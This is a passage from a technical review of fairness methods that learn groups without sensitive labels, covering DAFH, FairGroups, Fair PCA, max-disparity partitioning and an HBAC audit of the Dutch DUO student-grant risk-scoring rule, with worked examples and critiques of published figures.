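The accuracy results have another explanation unrelated to fairness, which is that DAFH is a more flexible model than the pooled baseline. The baseline is a single logistic regression, so its boundary between approvals and refusals must be straight. DAFH uses a neural network with 100 hidden units to choose between two logistic regressions, so its combined boundary can bend. With 14 numerical features, DAFH has about 1,700 adjustable parameters, compared with 15 for the baseline. This flexibility would very likely improve accuracy on some datasets even if the groups meant nothing.

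A flexible enough pooled model could do the same without groups. Dwork and colleagues point out that some types of classifier, such as decision trees of unlimited size, are "already decoupled", because a single tree can contain a different rule for each group. This applies especially to DAFH because its groups are a function of the features, so such a pooled model can make any prediction that DAFH makes.

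The k-means results roughly show how much the choice of groups matters. On Adult, clustering alone accounts for 1.6 of the 2.1 points by which DAFH beats the pooled classifier, and on German credit for 2.4 of 3.5. So a method that forms groups without using rationality, envy or even the outcome can achieve most of the improvement on those datasets. On Bank, k-means gains almost nothing and DAFH gains 1.3 points, which is the best evidence that learning the groups and classifiers together can help, although a pooled neural network might do as well there.

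Tan, Wang and colleagues note in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* that researchers have tested DAFH and related methods mainly on simple tables. In their own experiments, they trained separate classifiers for recorded groups on top of a shared image model. Splitting by age lowered the AUC of the worst-served group from 75.13% to 73.73% on the HAM10000 skin images, although splitting by sex or race raised it on a set of glaucoma images. Unlike DAFH, their proposed method compares each group's separate classifier with the pooled one on validation data, and one version keeps whichever does better.

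A fairer test would compare DAFH with a pooled neural network of about the same size, trained on the same features. It would also include random partitions and k-means, each with the same number of logistic regressions as DAFH. If DAFH beat the random partitions but not the neural network, its groups would be useful for prediction but unnecessary. The researchers should use the same records for every method and choose all settings on validation data, leaving the test data for the final comparison.

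They should then calculate each method's error rates and approval rates for the same recorded groups, including combinations such as race and sex. To test rationality, they would check whether any of these groups does worse than it would under the pooled classifier. Envy-freeness takes more care to test because members of one racial group may belong to different learned groups. They could check whether the racial group as a whole would have done better if all its members had used classifier 1, or if all had used classifier 2. They could make these comparisons on Adult and COMPAS, which record race and sex, without giving DAFH either attribute during training.

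## Searching for the partition with the largest disparity

The methods described so far mostly group people who are similar, whom the model serves badly, or who would do better with their own classifier. Two newer methods choose groups to maximise the disparity between them. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) proposes FairGroups, which divides a continuous sensitive attribute, such as skin tone, into the ranges whose outcome rates differ most. FairGroups replaces conventional categories but still requires sensitive data. A developer must know everyone's skin tone to form the groups, and the skin tone of each new person whose prediction the method corrects.

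The max-disparity partition, a 2026 method, uses no group labels. It searches for the two groups between which the performance of a common data compression technique differs most.

### How FairGroups scores a partition

An audit by skin tone needs boundaries between groups, because skin tone itself has none. Shilova and colleagues measure it mainly by the individual typology angle (ITA), which dermatologists calculate from colour:

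$$\text{ITA}=\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180°}{\pi}$$

Here $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. A skin colour with $L^*=65$ and $b^*=15$ has an angle of 45°, and darker skin has a lower angle. The six Fitzpatrick skin categories correspond to fixed ranges of this angle, so their boundaries are the same for every model and population.

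FairGroups moves the boundaries to wherever they make the following score largest:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,(r_k-\bar r)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people in group $k$, $r_k$ is the group's rate of positive outcomes and $\bar r$ is the overall rate. This is the variance of the group rates, weighted by group size. The outcomes can be either the recorded labels or a model's predictions.

With two groups, write $p$ for the share of people in group 1 and $g=r_1-r_0$ for the gap. The overall rate is $p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0$, so group 1 differs from it by $(1-p)g$ and group 0 by $-pg$. The score is then

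$$p(1-p)^2g^2+(1-p)p^2g^2=p(1-p)\,g^2$$

If a group with 2% of the population has a positive rate 60 percentage points below everyone else's, the score is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.36 = 0.007. Two equal-sized groups with a gap of 20 points score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.010. FairGroups would therefore choose the equal-sized split, even though the other gap is three times as large.

Shilova and colleagues want this behaviour because a very small group can have an extreme rate by chance. But it also means that FairGroups may merge a small group with a real disadvantage into a larger one. The subgroup fairness score of Kearns and colleagues also weights by size and has the same weakness.

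The score never falls when a group splits in two, so the developer must fix the number of groups in advance. FairGroups also requires each group to cover a single unbroken range of skin tones, so the search can't just separate positive outcomes from negative ones.

### Finding the boundaries

The algorithm first divides the attribute's range into a grid of narrow intervals and counts the people and the positive outcomes in each. It uses running totals of these counts to compute the positive rate for every range between two grid points. It then tries every set of boundaries and keeps the one with the highest score.

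Suppose 100 people fall into four intervals, ordered from darkest to lightest. The intervals contain 10, 40, 40 and 10 people, with positive rates of 10%, 30%, 60% and 70%. One boundary divides the intervals into two groups, and it can go in three places.

| Boundary after | Group sizes | Positive rates | Gap (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval 1 | 10 and 90 | 10% and 48% | 38 | 0.013 |
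| Interval 2 | 50 and 50 | 26% and 62% | 36 | 0.032 |
| Interval 3 | 90 and 10 | 41% and 70% | 29 | 0.008 |

The search selects the second boundary, although its gap is slightly smaller than the first's. The result is exact for this grid, but a finer grid might contain a better boundary. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching about 1.9 million with 50 intervals and six groups. Shilova and colleagues also apply the search to two attributes at once, such as lightness and hue, using rectangles instead of ranges. They identify the amount of computation this requires as a problem for future work.

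The paper's faster alternative runs k-means on the positive rates of the individual intervals. In the example, it would put 10% and 30% in one cluster and 60% and 70% in the other, which gives the same boundary as the full search.

K-means groups the intervals using only their rates, not their positions. If a model favoured medium skin tones, the lightest and darkest people could end up in one group and people with medium skin tones in another. Shilova and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the positive rate only rises or only falls as skin gets lighter.

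This version of k-means also gives an interval with 10 people as much influence as one with 1,000. In artificial data with five known levels of discrimination, that made little difference when people were spread evenly over the range (k-means scored 0.067 and FairGroups 0.068). When most people were near the middle, k-means scored 0.025, while FairGroups and the true groups both scored 0.032.

### Comparison with the Fitzpatrick categories

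Shilova and colleagues tested the method on 84,602 pictures of women from CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset. They trained an image model to predict whether annotators had labelled each woman "attractive". They acknowledge that this label is biased and chose it only as an illustration. A proprietary algorithm designed to match measurements from a physical device estimated skin tone from each photo. The model predicted "attractive" less often for women with darker skin.

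With six groups defined by ITA, the Fitzpatrick categories scored 0.078, k-means 0.089 and FairGroups 0.092. The square root of the score gives the typical distance between a person's group rate and the overall rate. This distance was about 28 percentage points for Fitzpatrick and 30 for FairGroups, so the conventional categories already captured most of the disparity.

FairGroups was also bound to score at least as high as the Fitzpatrick categories on these pictures, apart from small errors due to the grid, because those categories are six ranges of ITA and a search over all ranges would consider them. A fairer comparison uses pictures that the search didn't. On 26,906 faces from FFHQ, another collection, the boundaries learned from CelebA scored 0.090 and the Fitzpatrick categories scored 0.079. This shows that the boundaries work for new faces. It doesn't show that they would suit another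 model, because FFHQ has no attractiveness labels and the test used the CelebA model's predictions instead.

The advantage was larger over cruder categories. Splitting CelebA at a lightness of 60, a threshold from earlier research, scored 0.045, while the best single boundary scored 0.079. Shilova and colleagues write that both groups under the old threshold had rates close to the overall rate, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model was fair. The score of 0.045 contradicts this, because $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25 and the two groups' rates must therefore differ by at least 42 percentage points.

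A comparison with four groups defined by both lightness and hue better supports the paper's argument. One of the conventional groups had a rate close to the average, but the corresponding FairGroups group, with different boundaries, had a rate about 20 points below it. The conventional group combined women whom the model treated differently, so the disadvantage did not show in the group's average.

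Shilova and colleagues also compared the annotators' labels with the model's predictions by forming groups from the labels and calculating the model's positive rates for the same groups. For the darkest skin tones, the model's rate was significantly further below average than the annotators' rate, so training had amplified the bias in the labels.

### Correcting predictions group by group

To reduce the disparity, Shilova and colleagues adjust the model's scores after training. They move each group's score distribution towards a common one while keeping the order of people within the group. Suppose the median score is 0.3 in the darkest group and 0.7 in the lightest, and the common distribution has a median of 0.5. A full correction would move both medians to 0.5 and treat the other percentiles in the same way. A setting lets the developer leave some of the difference in place.

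They applied the correction three times, each time with a different set of six groups, and then measured how strongly the predictions still depended on ITA.

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | Dependence on skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.793 | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick | 0.782 | 0.095 |
| K-means | 0.783 | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 0.781 | 0.039 |

FairGroups reduced the dependence by more than two-thirds and Fitzpatrick by a quarter, at almost the same accuracy. This is probably because the correction reduces differences between groups but does little about differences within them. If the positive rate falls from 60% to 40% between the lightest and darkest members of one group, most of that difference will remain. FairGroups places its boundaries to separate different rates, so the rates vary less within its groups.

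More, narrower groups might achieve the same thing without a search, if each had enough people. Shilova and colleagues don't test this, or compare FairGroups with six groups of equal size. The choice of boundaries may therefore matter less in practice than the comparison with Fitzpatrick suggests.

### The dependence measure

The last column of the table is an estimate of the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) coefficient, or maximal correlation. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed it as a fairness measure for attributes that have no natural groups. For two variables $A$ and $B$, it is

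$$\text{HGR}(A,B)=\sup_{f,g}\;\rho\big(f(A),g(B)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation, and $f$ and $g$ can be any functions with a finite, non-zero variance. The measure looks for the transformations of the two variables that make them correlate most strongly.

Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to everyone with medium skin and to nobody with light or dark skin. If light and dark skin are equally common and equally far from the middle, the ordinary correlation between skin tone and prediction is zero. But a function of skin tone that equals 1 for medium skin and 0 otherwise matches the prediction exactly, so the HGR coefficient is 1. An HGR coefficient of 0 means the variables are independent.

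No computer can try every function, and trying too many on a finite sample is misleading. If everyone in the sample has a different skin tone, some function can assign each tone that person's prediction, which gives a correlation of 1 even when there is no real relationship. Estimators therefore either restrict the functions or approximate the coefficient in another way. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, warn that the estimator of Mary and colleagues can be inaccurate because it combines an approximation with an upper bound and its result depends on how it divides the data into intervals. Giuliani and Lombardi instead use polynomials whose degree the user chooses.

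The choice of estimator matters here because the FairGroups figures do not agree with each other. For a yes-or-no prediction, the square of the exact HGR coefficient is the variance of the positive rate across skin tones, divided by the variance of the prediction itself. The six groups alone account for a variance of 0.092, and a yes-or-no prediction has a variance of at most 0.25. The coefficient before correction should therefore be at least

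$$\sqrt{0.092/0.25}\approx 0.61$$

but Shilova and colleagues report 0.126. Using the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no predictions would not explain the difference, because the maximum over functions includes the one that turns scores into predictions. The estimator may explain it. If they used the same estimator throughout, the order of the rows in the table is still informative, but 0.039 doesn't show that the corrected predictions are almost independent of skin tone.

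*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) points out that the coefficient also does not measure the size of the effect on people. If skin tone alone determined how much customers could borrow, the coefficient would be 1 whether the amounts differed by 10 euros or 10,000.

### Groups that a shared compression serves unequally

The max-disparity partition concerns a different kind of disparity, in how well compressed data represent people. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a long list of features with a few numbers, which give each person's position along the directions in which people vary most. Reconstructing the original features from these numbers leaves an error, measured as a squared distance. PCA minimizes the total error over everyone, so it may represent some groups more accurately than others.

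Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found that reconstruction error in a collection of face photographs was higher for women than for men, even in samples with equal numbers of both.

They don't compare the errors directly, because some groups are hard to compress in any direction. Instead, they subtract the error that a group would have if PCA were run on that group alone. Write $A$ for the group's data, $AP$ for its reconstruction from the shared directions and $\hat A$ for its best possible reconstruction from the same number of directions. The group's loss is

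$$\text{loss}(A,P)=\|A-AP\|^2-\|A-\hat A\|^2$$

Their remedy, Fair PCA, chooses the shared directions that minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses. Samadi and colleagues prove that the two losses are equal at the optimum. In the face data, Fair PCA reduced the loss for women and increased it for men.

Fair PCA needs to know who belongs to which group. The max-disparity method tries to supply that information by looking for the two groups $A$ and $B$ with the largest difference in average loss:

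$$\max_{A,B}\;\left|\frac{\text{loss}(A,P)}{|A|}-\frac{\text{loss}(B,P)}{|B|}\right|$$

The search algorithm adapts a technique that engineers developed in the 1980s to divide electronic circuits into two parts. It starts from randomly chosen people and assigns everyone else to one of two groups. It then goes through the data repeatedly, moving people between groups to widen the difference in loss. Each group must contain at least five times as many people as there are features. The search is greedy, so it improves the partition step by step and can stop at a good partition that isn't the best.

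The main test used 2,000 records from a public dataset on students in higher education. Each had 36 features, including gender, nationality, course and grades, and PCA reduced these to nine numbers. The algorithm received no group labels, but some sensitive attributes were among its ordinary features. It also received information about the outcome, because preprocessing replaced each category, such as a course, with the graduation rate of its students.

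The greedy search split the students into groups of 1,258 and 742, whose average losses differed by 5.40. Simulated annealing, a slower search that sometimes accepts a worse partition to avoid getting stuck, found a difference of only 4.66. On the credit card default and diabetes data, however, simulated annealing found larger differences than the greedy search (2.57 against 2.31, and 5.09 against 4.86), so the greedy search missed the best partition in both.

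### The effect of Fair PCA on the student groups

"Learning Group Partitions for Fairness Without Sensitive Attributes" then applies Fair PCA to the learned groups and to two partitions based on recorded features. The first separates daytime from evening students, and the second separates students with low grades and unpaid tuition fees from everyone else. The paper uses these features because they helped to describe the learned groups, as a later section explains.

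| Partition | Group sizes | Average losses before | Difference before | Average losses after | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned groups | 1,258 and 742 | 0.06 and 5.46 | 5.40 | 1.77 and 1.48 | 0.29 |
| Day or evening attendance | 1,808 and 192 | 2.20 and 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Low grades and unpaid fees | 191 and 1,809 | 0.42 and 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.00 |

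The correction closed about 95% of the difference in average loss between the learned groups, but much of that came from making the better-served group worse off. Average loss in that group, which contained 63% of the students, rose from 0.06 to 1.77. The higher of the two groups' average losses fell from 5.46 to 1.77, or by about two-thirds. *Learning Group Partitions for Fairness Without Sensitive Attributes* reports this reduction as about 94%, but that is the reduction in the difference between the groups.

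A less extreme option is to add the highest group loss to the usual PCA objective with a weight that the developer chooses, as Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) do in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small weight reduces the highest loss roughly in proportion to the weight, while the overall error grows only with its square. Halving a small weight would thus halve the reduction in the highest loss but cut the increase in overall error by about three-quarters. In other cases, a small weight has no effect.

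It is also unclear how the correction would affect decisions about students. Suppose a university uses the nine numbers to predict who will drop out. If the discarded information is unrelated to dropping out, a group with a high reconstruction loss may still get equally accurate predictions. The experiments measured only reconstruction, so they don't show that the 742 students would be treated worse.

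### Two formulas for the loss

The developers describe their loss as the gap between a group's reconstruction from the shared directions and its own best reconstruction. They contrast this with the loss of Samadi and colleagues, which they say measures raw error, although it subtracts the group's best possible error too. Their description fits two formulas:

$$\underbrace{\|A-AP\|^2-\|A-\hat A\|^2}_{\text{extra error}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\|AP-\hat A\|^2}_{\text{distance between reconstructions}}$$

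The extra error and the average squared distance between the two reconstructions are not equal in general. Suppose a group's data have a variance of 4 horizontally and 3 vertically, and PCA keeps only one direction. The group's own best direction is horizontal, which leaves an average error of 3. If the shared direction is vertical, the error is 4, so the extra error is 1. But the reconstructions from these two directions are at right angles, so the average squared distance between them is 4 + 3 = 7.

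If both variances were 4, the group would lose nothing by using the vertical direction, but the distance would still be 8. The distance is never smaller than the extra error, and the two are equal only if the shared directions capture none of the group's variation outside its own best directions. An algorithm that computes the distance when the definition refers to the extra error can therefore report a large disparity between groups that PCA serves equally well.

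The published figures can't be extra errors under an ordinary PCA of all 2,000 students. Ordinary PCA has the smallest total error of any projection onto nine directions. The errors subtracted in the first formula are the same before and after the correction, so the average loss over all students can't fall when Fair PCA replaces ordinary PCA. For the learned groups, this average is

$$\frac{1258\times0.06+742\times5.46}{2000}\approx2.06\;\text{ before, and }\;\frac{1258\times1.77+742\times1.48}{2000}\approx1.66\;\text{ after}$$

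For the other two partitions, the loss fell in both groups, which is also impossible. The remaining difference of 0.29 is another sign of a problem, because Samadi and colleagues proved that the best solution for two groups leaves no difference between them.

One explanation is that the algorithm computed the distance between reconstructions, which can fall for both groups at once. Another is that the "before" figures don't come from ordinary PCA. The developers attribute the large disparity partly to the projection changing with the groups, but ordinary PCA on all the students gives the same projection however they are grouped. If the algorithm fitted the projection mainly to the larger group, it would have created some of the disparity it reported.

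The values 5.40, 1.14 and 0.30 therefore don't measure how much accuracy any group loses when PCA treats all students together, and the "after" figures don't show how much Fair PCA would help. To find out, the developers would need to recalculate every figure with the first formula, using a single PCA of all the students as the baseline.

### Why a maximised disparity is almost always larger

Even with a consistent formula, a learned disparity of 5.40 would not show that the learned groups matter more than day or evening attendance, which has a disparity of 1.14. There are more than $10^{600}$ ways to divide 2,000 students into two groups. With 36 features, the minimum group size is 180, so the search could have chosen the 192 evening students or the 191 students with low grades and unpaid fees. A perfect search would always return a disparity at least as large as those of these two partitions,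 and a greedy search would return a smaller one only if it missed the better partition.

The maximum disparity can be large even when the data contain no groups. Suppose people are spread evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, and PCA keeps only the horizontal direction. Group A contains everyone within 45 degrees of the horizontal axis, on either side of the circle, and group B contains everyone else. Horizontal is the best single direction for group A, so its loss is zero. Group B would do best with the vertical direction, and its average loss is about 0.64, compared with a total variance of 1. A random division of the same people would give a difference in loss close to zero.

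The developers could make a more useful comparison by running the same search on data without hidden groups. To create such data, they could shuffle each feature separately among the students, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. If the search still found a disparity of about 5, the original result would be no evidence of a hidden group. They could repeat the shuffle and search many times to see how often chance produces a disparity as large as the one in the real data.

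## An audit of Dutch student grants checked against official statistics

Researchers have tested learned groups on one real system that a government had already admitted was discriminatory. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) clustered Dutch students without any record of their ethnicity, then compared the clusters with official statistics on where the students and their parents were born.

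### The scoring rule and the apology

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a grant for doing so. Between 2012 and 2023, the education agency DUO gave every recipient a risk score to help decide whose address to check. The score came from a simple rule, not from machine learning:

$$\text{risk score}=R_1\times(R_2+R_3)$$

$R_1$ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2), 1.1 for the higher levels (MBO 3-4), 1.0 for higher professional education (HBO) and 0.8 for university. $R_2$ is generally higher for younger students and for those who live closer to their parents. $R_3$ adds up to 30 points for certain mismatches in a student's recorded age.

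A 17-year-old on an MBO 1-2 course who lived 1.5 km from her parents would score 95 × 1.2 = 114. At university she would score 76. A 20-year-old university student living 60 km from his parents would score 16. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, and nobody who lived more than 20 km from their parents could score that high. DUO's staff went through the lists in order of score and chose by hand whom to check.

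*Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), a report by the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit, traces the three criteria to staff experience and common sense. It finds no sign that DUO had ever examined whether the rule affected some demographic groups more than others, although the criteria had been public since 2012.

In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against DUO had a migration background. The minister later told the lower house of parliament that the government had immediately ordered DUO to stop using the risk model. On 1 March 2024 he apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, according to a letter he sent in May, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie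 van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2024), DUO more often checked students who lived near their parents, and children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average.

According to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, a court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, and in November the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2026) told parliament in April 2026 that DUO was also receiving claims for damages.

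The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic background, and DUO had no such data on its students. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, therefore linked DUO's files to its own records and released totals for groups of students. Holstege and colleagues, who all worked for Algorithm Audit at some point during the project, used these totals to check their clusters.

### Hierarchical bias-aware clustering

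Their method, hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC), comes from a 2021 paper by Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya on recommendation systems. An auditor first chooses a bias metric, which gives each person a number. In this audit, the number is 1 for students rated high risk and 0 for everyone else.

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one in which the metric has the highest standard deviation.
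3. Split that cluster in two by the similarity of people's features.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough and at least one has an average metric no lower than the original cluster's.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set number of rounds is over.

For a yes-or-no metric, the standard deviation is highest when half the cluster is rated high risk. A cluster with a 50% rate has a standard deviation of 0.50 and a cluster with a 3% rate has one of 0.17, so the algorithm would try to split the 50% cluster first.

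Because the students' features are categories, Holstege and colleagues split clusters with k-modes, a version of k-means that describes the centre of a cluster by the most common category of each feature. They assign each new person to the cluster whose centre differs from that person on the fewest features. Suppose one centre is "university, aged 19–20, 50–500 km" and another is "MBO 3-4, aged 15–18, 2–5 km". A 19-year-old MBO 3-4 student living 3 km from her parents differs from the first centre on two features and from the second on one, so she joins the second cluster. The method ignores the order of categories, so it treats 1–2 km as equally different from 2–5 km and 50–500 km.

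As published, the algorithm depends less on the bias metric than its name suggests. A cluster's average always lies between the averages of the two parts it is split into, so one part always meets the condition on averages in step 4, and only the minimum size can block a split. Holstege and colleagues allowed 1,000 rounds, enough to try every cluster, so the order of attempts doesn't affect the result either.

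The metric therefore affects the partition only through the choice of minimum cluster size. For the 2014 data, they tried 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and kept the size that best separated clusters with different metric values. Unlike the searches in the previous section, this procedure does not move people between groups to increase the disparity.

### False findings and how to limit them

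Some cluster will always have the highest rate of high-risk ratings, even when all the differences are due to chance. Suppose an auditor divides 1,000 students at random into ten groups of 100, and each student has the same 20% chance of a high-risk rating. The highest rate among the ten groups will typically be about 26%. If the auditor reports only that group, the group will seem to have been treated unfairly.

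Sample splitting deals with this problem by using different people to find the groups and to measure them. Holstege and colleagues used 80% of the students to form the clusters and choose the minimum size. They then assigned each of the other 20% to the cluster with the nearest centre and compared high-risk rates among those students only. In the random example, new students assigned to the group with the 26% rate would have a rate of about 20%.

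The auditor must then decide whether a difference among the new students is larger than chance would produce. The paper's main text proposes a bootstrapped null distribution. To build one, an auditor could repeatedly draw random groups of the same size as the cluster from everyone's metric values and record how far each group's average differs from the rest. If only 1% of the random groups differ by as much as the real cluster, chance is an unlikely explanation. The appendix instead describes a chi-squared test for yes-or-no metrics and a t-test for continuous ones. Holstege and colleagues used the chi-squared test on the DUO data.

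Testing several clusters increases the probability of a false finding. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the five clusters is tested at the 1% level. This keeps the overall probability of a false finding below 5%, but makes real differences harder to detect.

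### What the simulations found

Holstege and colleagues tested these corrections on artificial data with five true clusters, 1,000 people and two features, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In one scenario, the average metric was the same in every cluster. In the other, it rose in equal steps from −1 in the first cluster to 1 in the last.

When there was no true difference between the clusters, the data from the people used to form them still showed substantial differences. These disappeared in the data from held-out people, where the test could still detect real differences, though slightly less often. The Bonferroni correction reduced the false positive rate from far above 5% to within 5%, but it also made the test miss more real differences.

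A third experiment examined metrics based on a model's predictions, as in the DUO audit. Holstege and colleagues generated outcomes that were 1 or 0 with equal probability in every cluster and fitted a logistic regression to predict them. The t-test still often found significant differences in the predictions, because a fitted model gives slightly different predictions to people with different features even when the features are unrelated to the outcome.

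A permutation test avoided these false findings. It repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among people, which breaks any link between outcomes and features, and measures the differences in predictions after each shuffle. The ordinary test gave far fewer false findings when the metric was accuracy instead of the prediction itself.

The permutation test would not have worked for DUO's rule. Shuffling the outcomes changes a model's predictions only if the model is refitted to them, and DUO's weights were fixed. DUO also knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students. The ordinary test could therefore show that high-risk rates differed between clusters, but not whether the rates of grant misuse in each cluster justified those differences.

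The simulations are simple, as Holstege and colleagues acknowledge. They don't cover data with many features and few people, where a search is more likely to find patterns that are due to chance.

### The clusters in 2014 and 2019

The audit covers 298,882 students, of whom 248,649 received the grant in 2014 and 50,233 in 2019. The clustering used type of education, age band and distance band. It left out students whose risk was "unknown", usually because DUO had no address for their parents, so 214,599 students remained for 2014 and 38,976 for 2019.

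| Cluster | Share of students | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: university, mostly far from parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 2014: mainly HBO | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| 2014: more vocational students, closer to parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |
| 2019: HBO, all over 21, further from parents | 26% | 17% | 14% |
| 2019: 96% vocational, closer to parents | 74% | 46% | 36% |

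The worst-treated cluster in 2014 had 35,042 members. The 2019 cluster shares come from the held-out students. The number of clusters fell from three to two, probably because the population had changed. From 2015, new HBO and university students could no longer get the grant, so by 2019 most recipients were in vocational education.

All the differences in high-risk rates were significant at the 0.1% level, but with samples this large even small differences are significant. Among 42,920 held-out students from 2014, the rate was 18.88% in the mainly HBO cluster and 20.83% for everyone else. That two-point difference has a p-value of about two in a million. For 2019, the appendix gives rates of 17.29% and 46.34%, a difference of −29.05 points, but it prints the difference as −22.19, the figure for a 2014 cluster.

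### Comparison with migration background

The statistics count students as having a non-European migration background if they, or at least one parent, were born outside Europe. Statistics Netherlands provided the share of such students for each combination of four education types, five age bands and eight known distance bands, 160 in all. HBAC places everyone with the same combination in the same cluster, so Holstege and colleagues could estimate a cluster's share by averaging the shares for its combinations, weighted by their numbers of students. For example, a cluster with 100 students from a combination with a 60% share and 300 from one with a 20% share would have an estimated share of 30%.

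In both years, the cluster with the highest high-risk rate also had the highest share of students with a non-European background. The clustering had no access to that information, so the match isn't circular, but it is loose. By these estimates, 59% of students in the worst-treated cluster of 2014 had a Dutch or other European background, and about 65% of students with a non-European background were in the other two clusters.

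A single recorded category, MBO 1-2, identifies the group more sharply. In 2014, 63.3% of MBO 1-2 students had a non-European background, according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The addendum also describes an earlier HBAC run on the same 214,599 students, in which the worst-treated cluster contained only MBO 3-4 students. An auditor who looked only at that cluster would have missed the MBO 1-2 students, although DUO's rule gave them the highest education factor.

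Part of the match with migration background may come from older students, whose age lowered their risk scores under DUO's rule. Of recipients aged 25 to 50, 43.2% had a non-European background, and this age group was overrepresented in the worst-treated cluster of 2014.

### How much of the gap the clusters capture

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the hidden gap in high-risk rates between students with a non-European background and everyone else. About 20% of the scored students in 2014 were rated high risk, and Algorithm Audit reports that 36% of those had a non-European background. Combining these figures with the estimated make-up of the clusters gives high-risk rates of about 37% for students with a non-European background and 16% for the rest, a gap of about 22 points.

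If the rule had rated both groups high risk at the same rate within each cluster, it would have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others high risk. The rates would still have differed because more of the students with a non-European background were in the worst-treated cluster. Differences between clusters thus account for about 10 points of the 22-point gap. The remaining 12 come from differences within clusters, for example between students living at different distances from their parents.

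For 2019, the result depends on whether students with unknown risk are included. Algorithm Audit found that, among all recipients, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk in 2014, but 0.9 times as likely in 2019. For many migrants from outside Europe, including refugees, DUO didn't know the parents' address, so it gave these students a score of zero and they could not be rated high risk. Among students who did get a score in 2019, the same rough calculation gives high-risk rates of about 48% for those with a non-European background and 34% for the others. The clustering left out everyone with unknown risk, so the clusters reflect only the disadvantage among scored students.

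### Recovering the rule from its own inputs

HBAC clustered students by the same three features that DUO's rule used (education, age and distance from their parents), and its metric was the rule's output. Apart from the adjustment for mismatched ages, these features fully determine a student's score, so high-risk rates were bound to differ between clusters with different combinations of them. The high rates among vocational students living near their parents largely follow from the scoring table.

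Algorithm Audit points out that HBAC had no access to the rule's logic, but it did have the inputs and outputs, which would have been enough without clustering. With 214,599 students and 160 combinations, each combination has about 1,300 students on average. An auditor could calculate the high-risk rate for each one and see the rule almost directly. Clustering would be more useful for a model with dozens of features, where most combinations contain one person or nobody.

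The link to migration background comes entirely from Statistics Netherlands figures. Without them, an auditor would know that the rule gave high scores to a cluster of mainly vocational students, but not which protected group, if any, was overrepresented in it. The cluster could equally suggest discrimination by social class. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) treats the profiling as discrimination by both socio-economic status and race.

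The auditor no longer needed the clusters once the statistics were available. Kallus and colleagues proved that an auditor can calculate a hidden gap from two separate sources if the features both sources share determine the decision. In this case those features nearly determine it, so the auditor could apply DUO's scoring table to the 160 combinations and add up the results for each background. That calculation was also unnecessary, because Statistics Netherlands supplied the risk categories by migration background.

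### Disparities that arose after the score

Most of the disparity in who was checked arose after the scoring step, when staff selected students for a check. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 22% of all recipients and 36% of those rated high risk, but 63% of the 2,810 students selected. They were 6.2 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin, and 5.5 times as likely among students rated high risk. In 2019, the score no longer put them at a disadvantage overall, but they were still 3.6 times as likely to be selected.

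Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggests that the work instructions may have contributed. These told staff, for example, to exclude student housing from home visits and to consider whether a student was registered at a relative's address. HBAC could use "selected for a check" as its metric, but clusters based on education, age and distance could not show differences in how staff treated students who were alike on all three.

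### From a cluster to a finding of discrimination

Holstege and colleagues state that their tool alone cannot establish prohibited discrimination. They present it as a starting point for human experts, who would investigate how a cluster's characteristics relate to protected groups and assess whether the difference in treatment is lawful. EU law allows a practice that disadvantages a protected group if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

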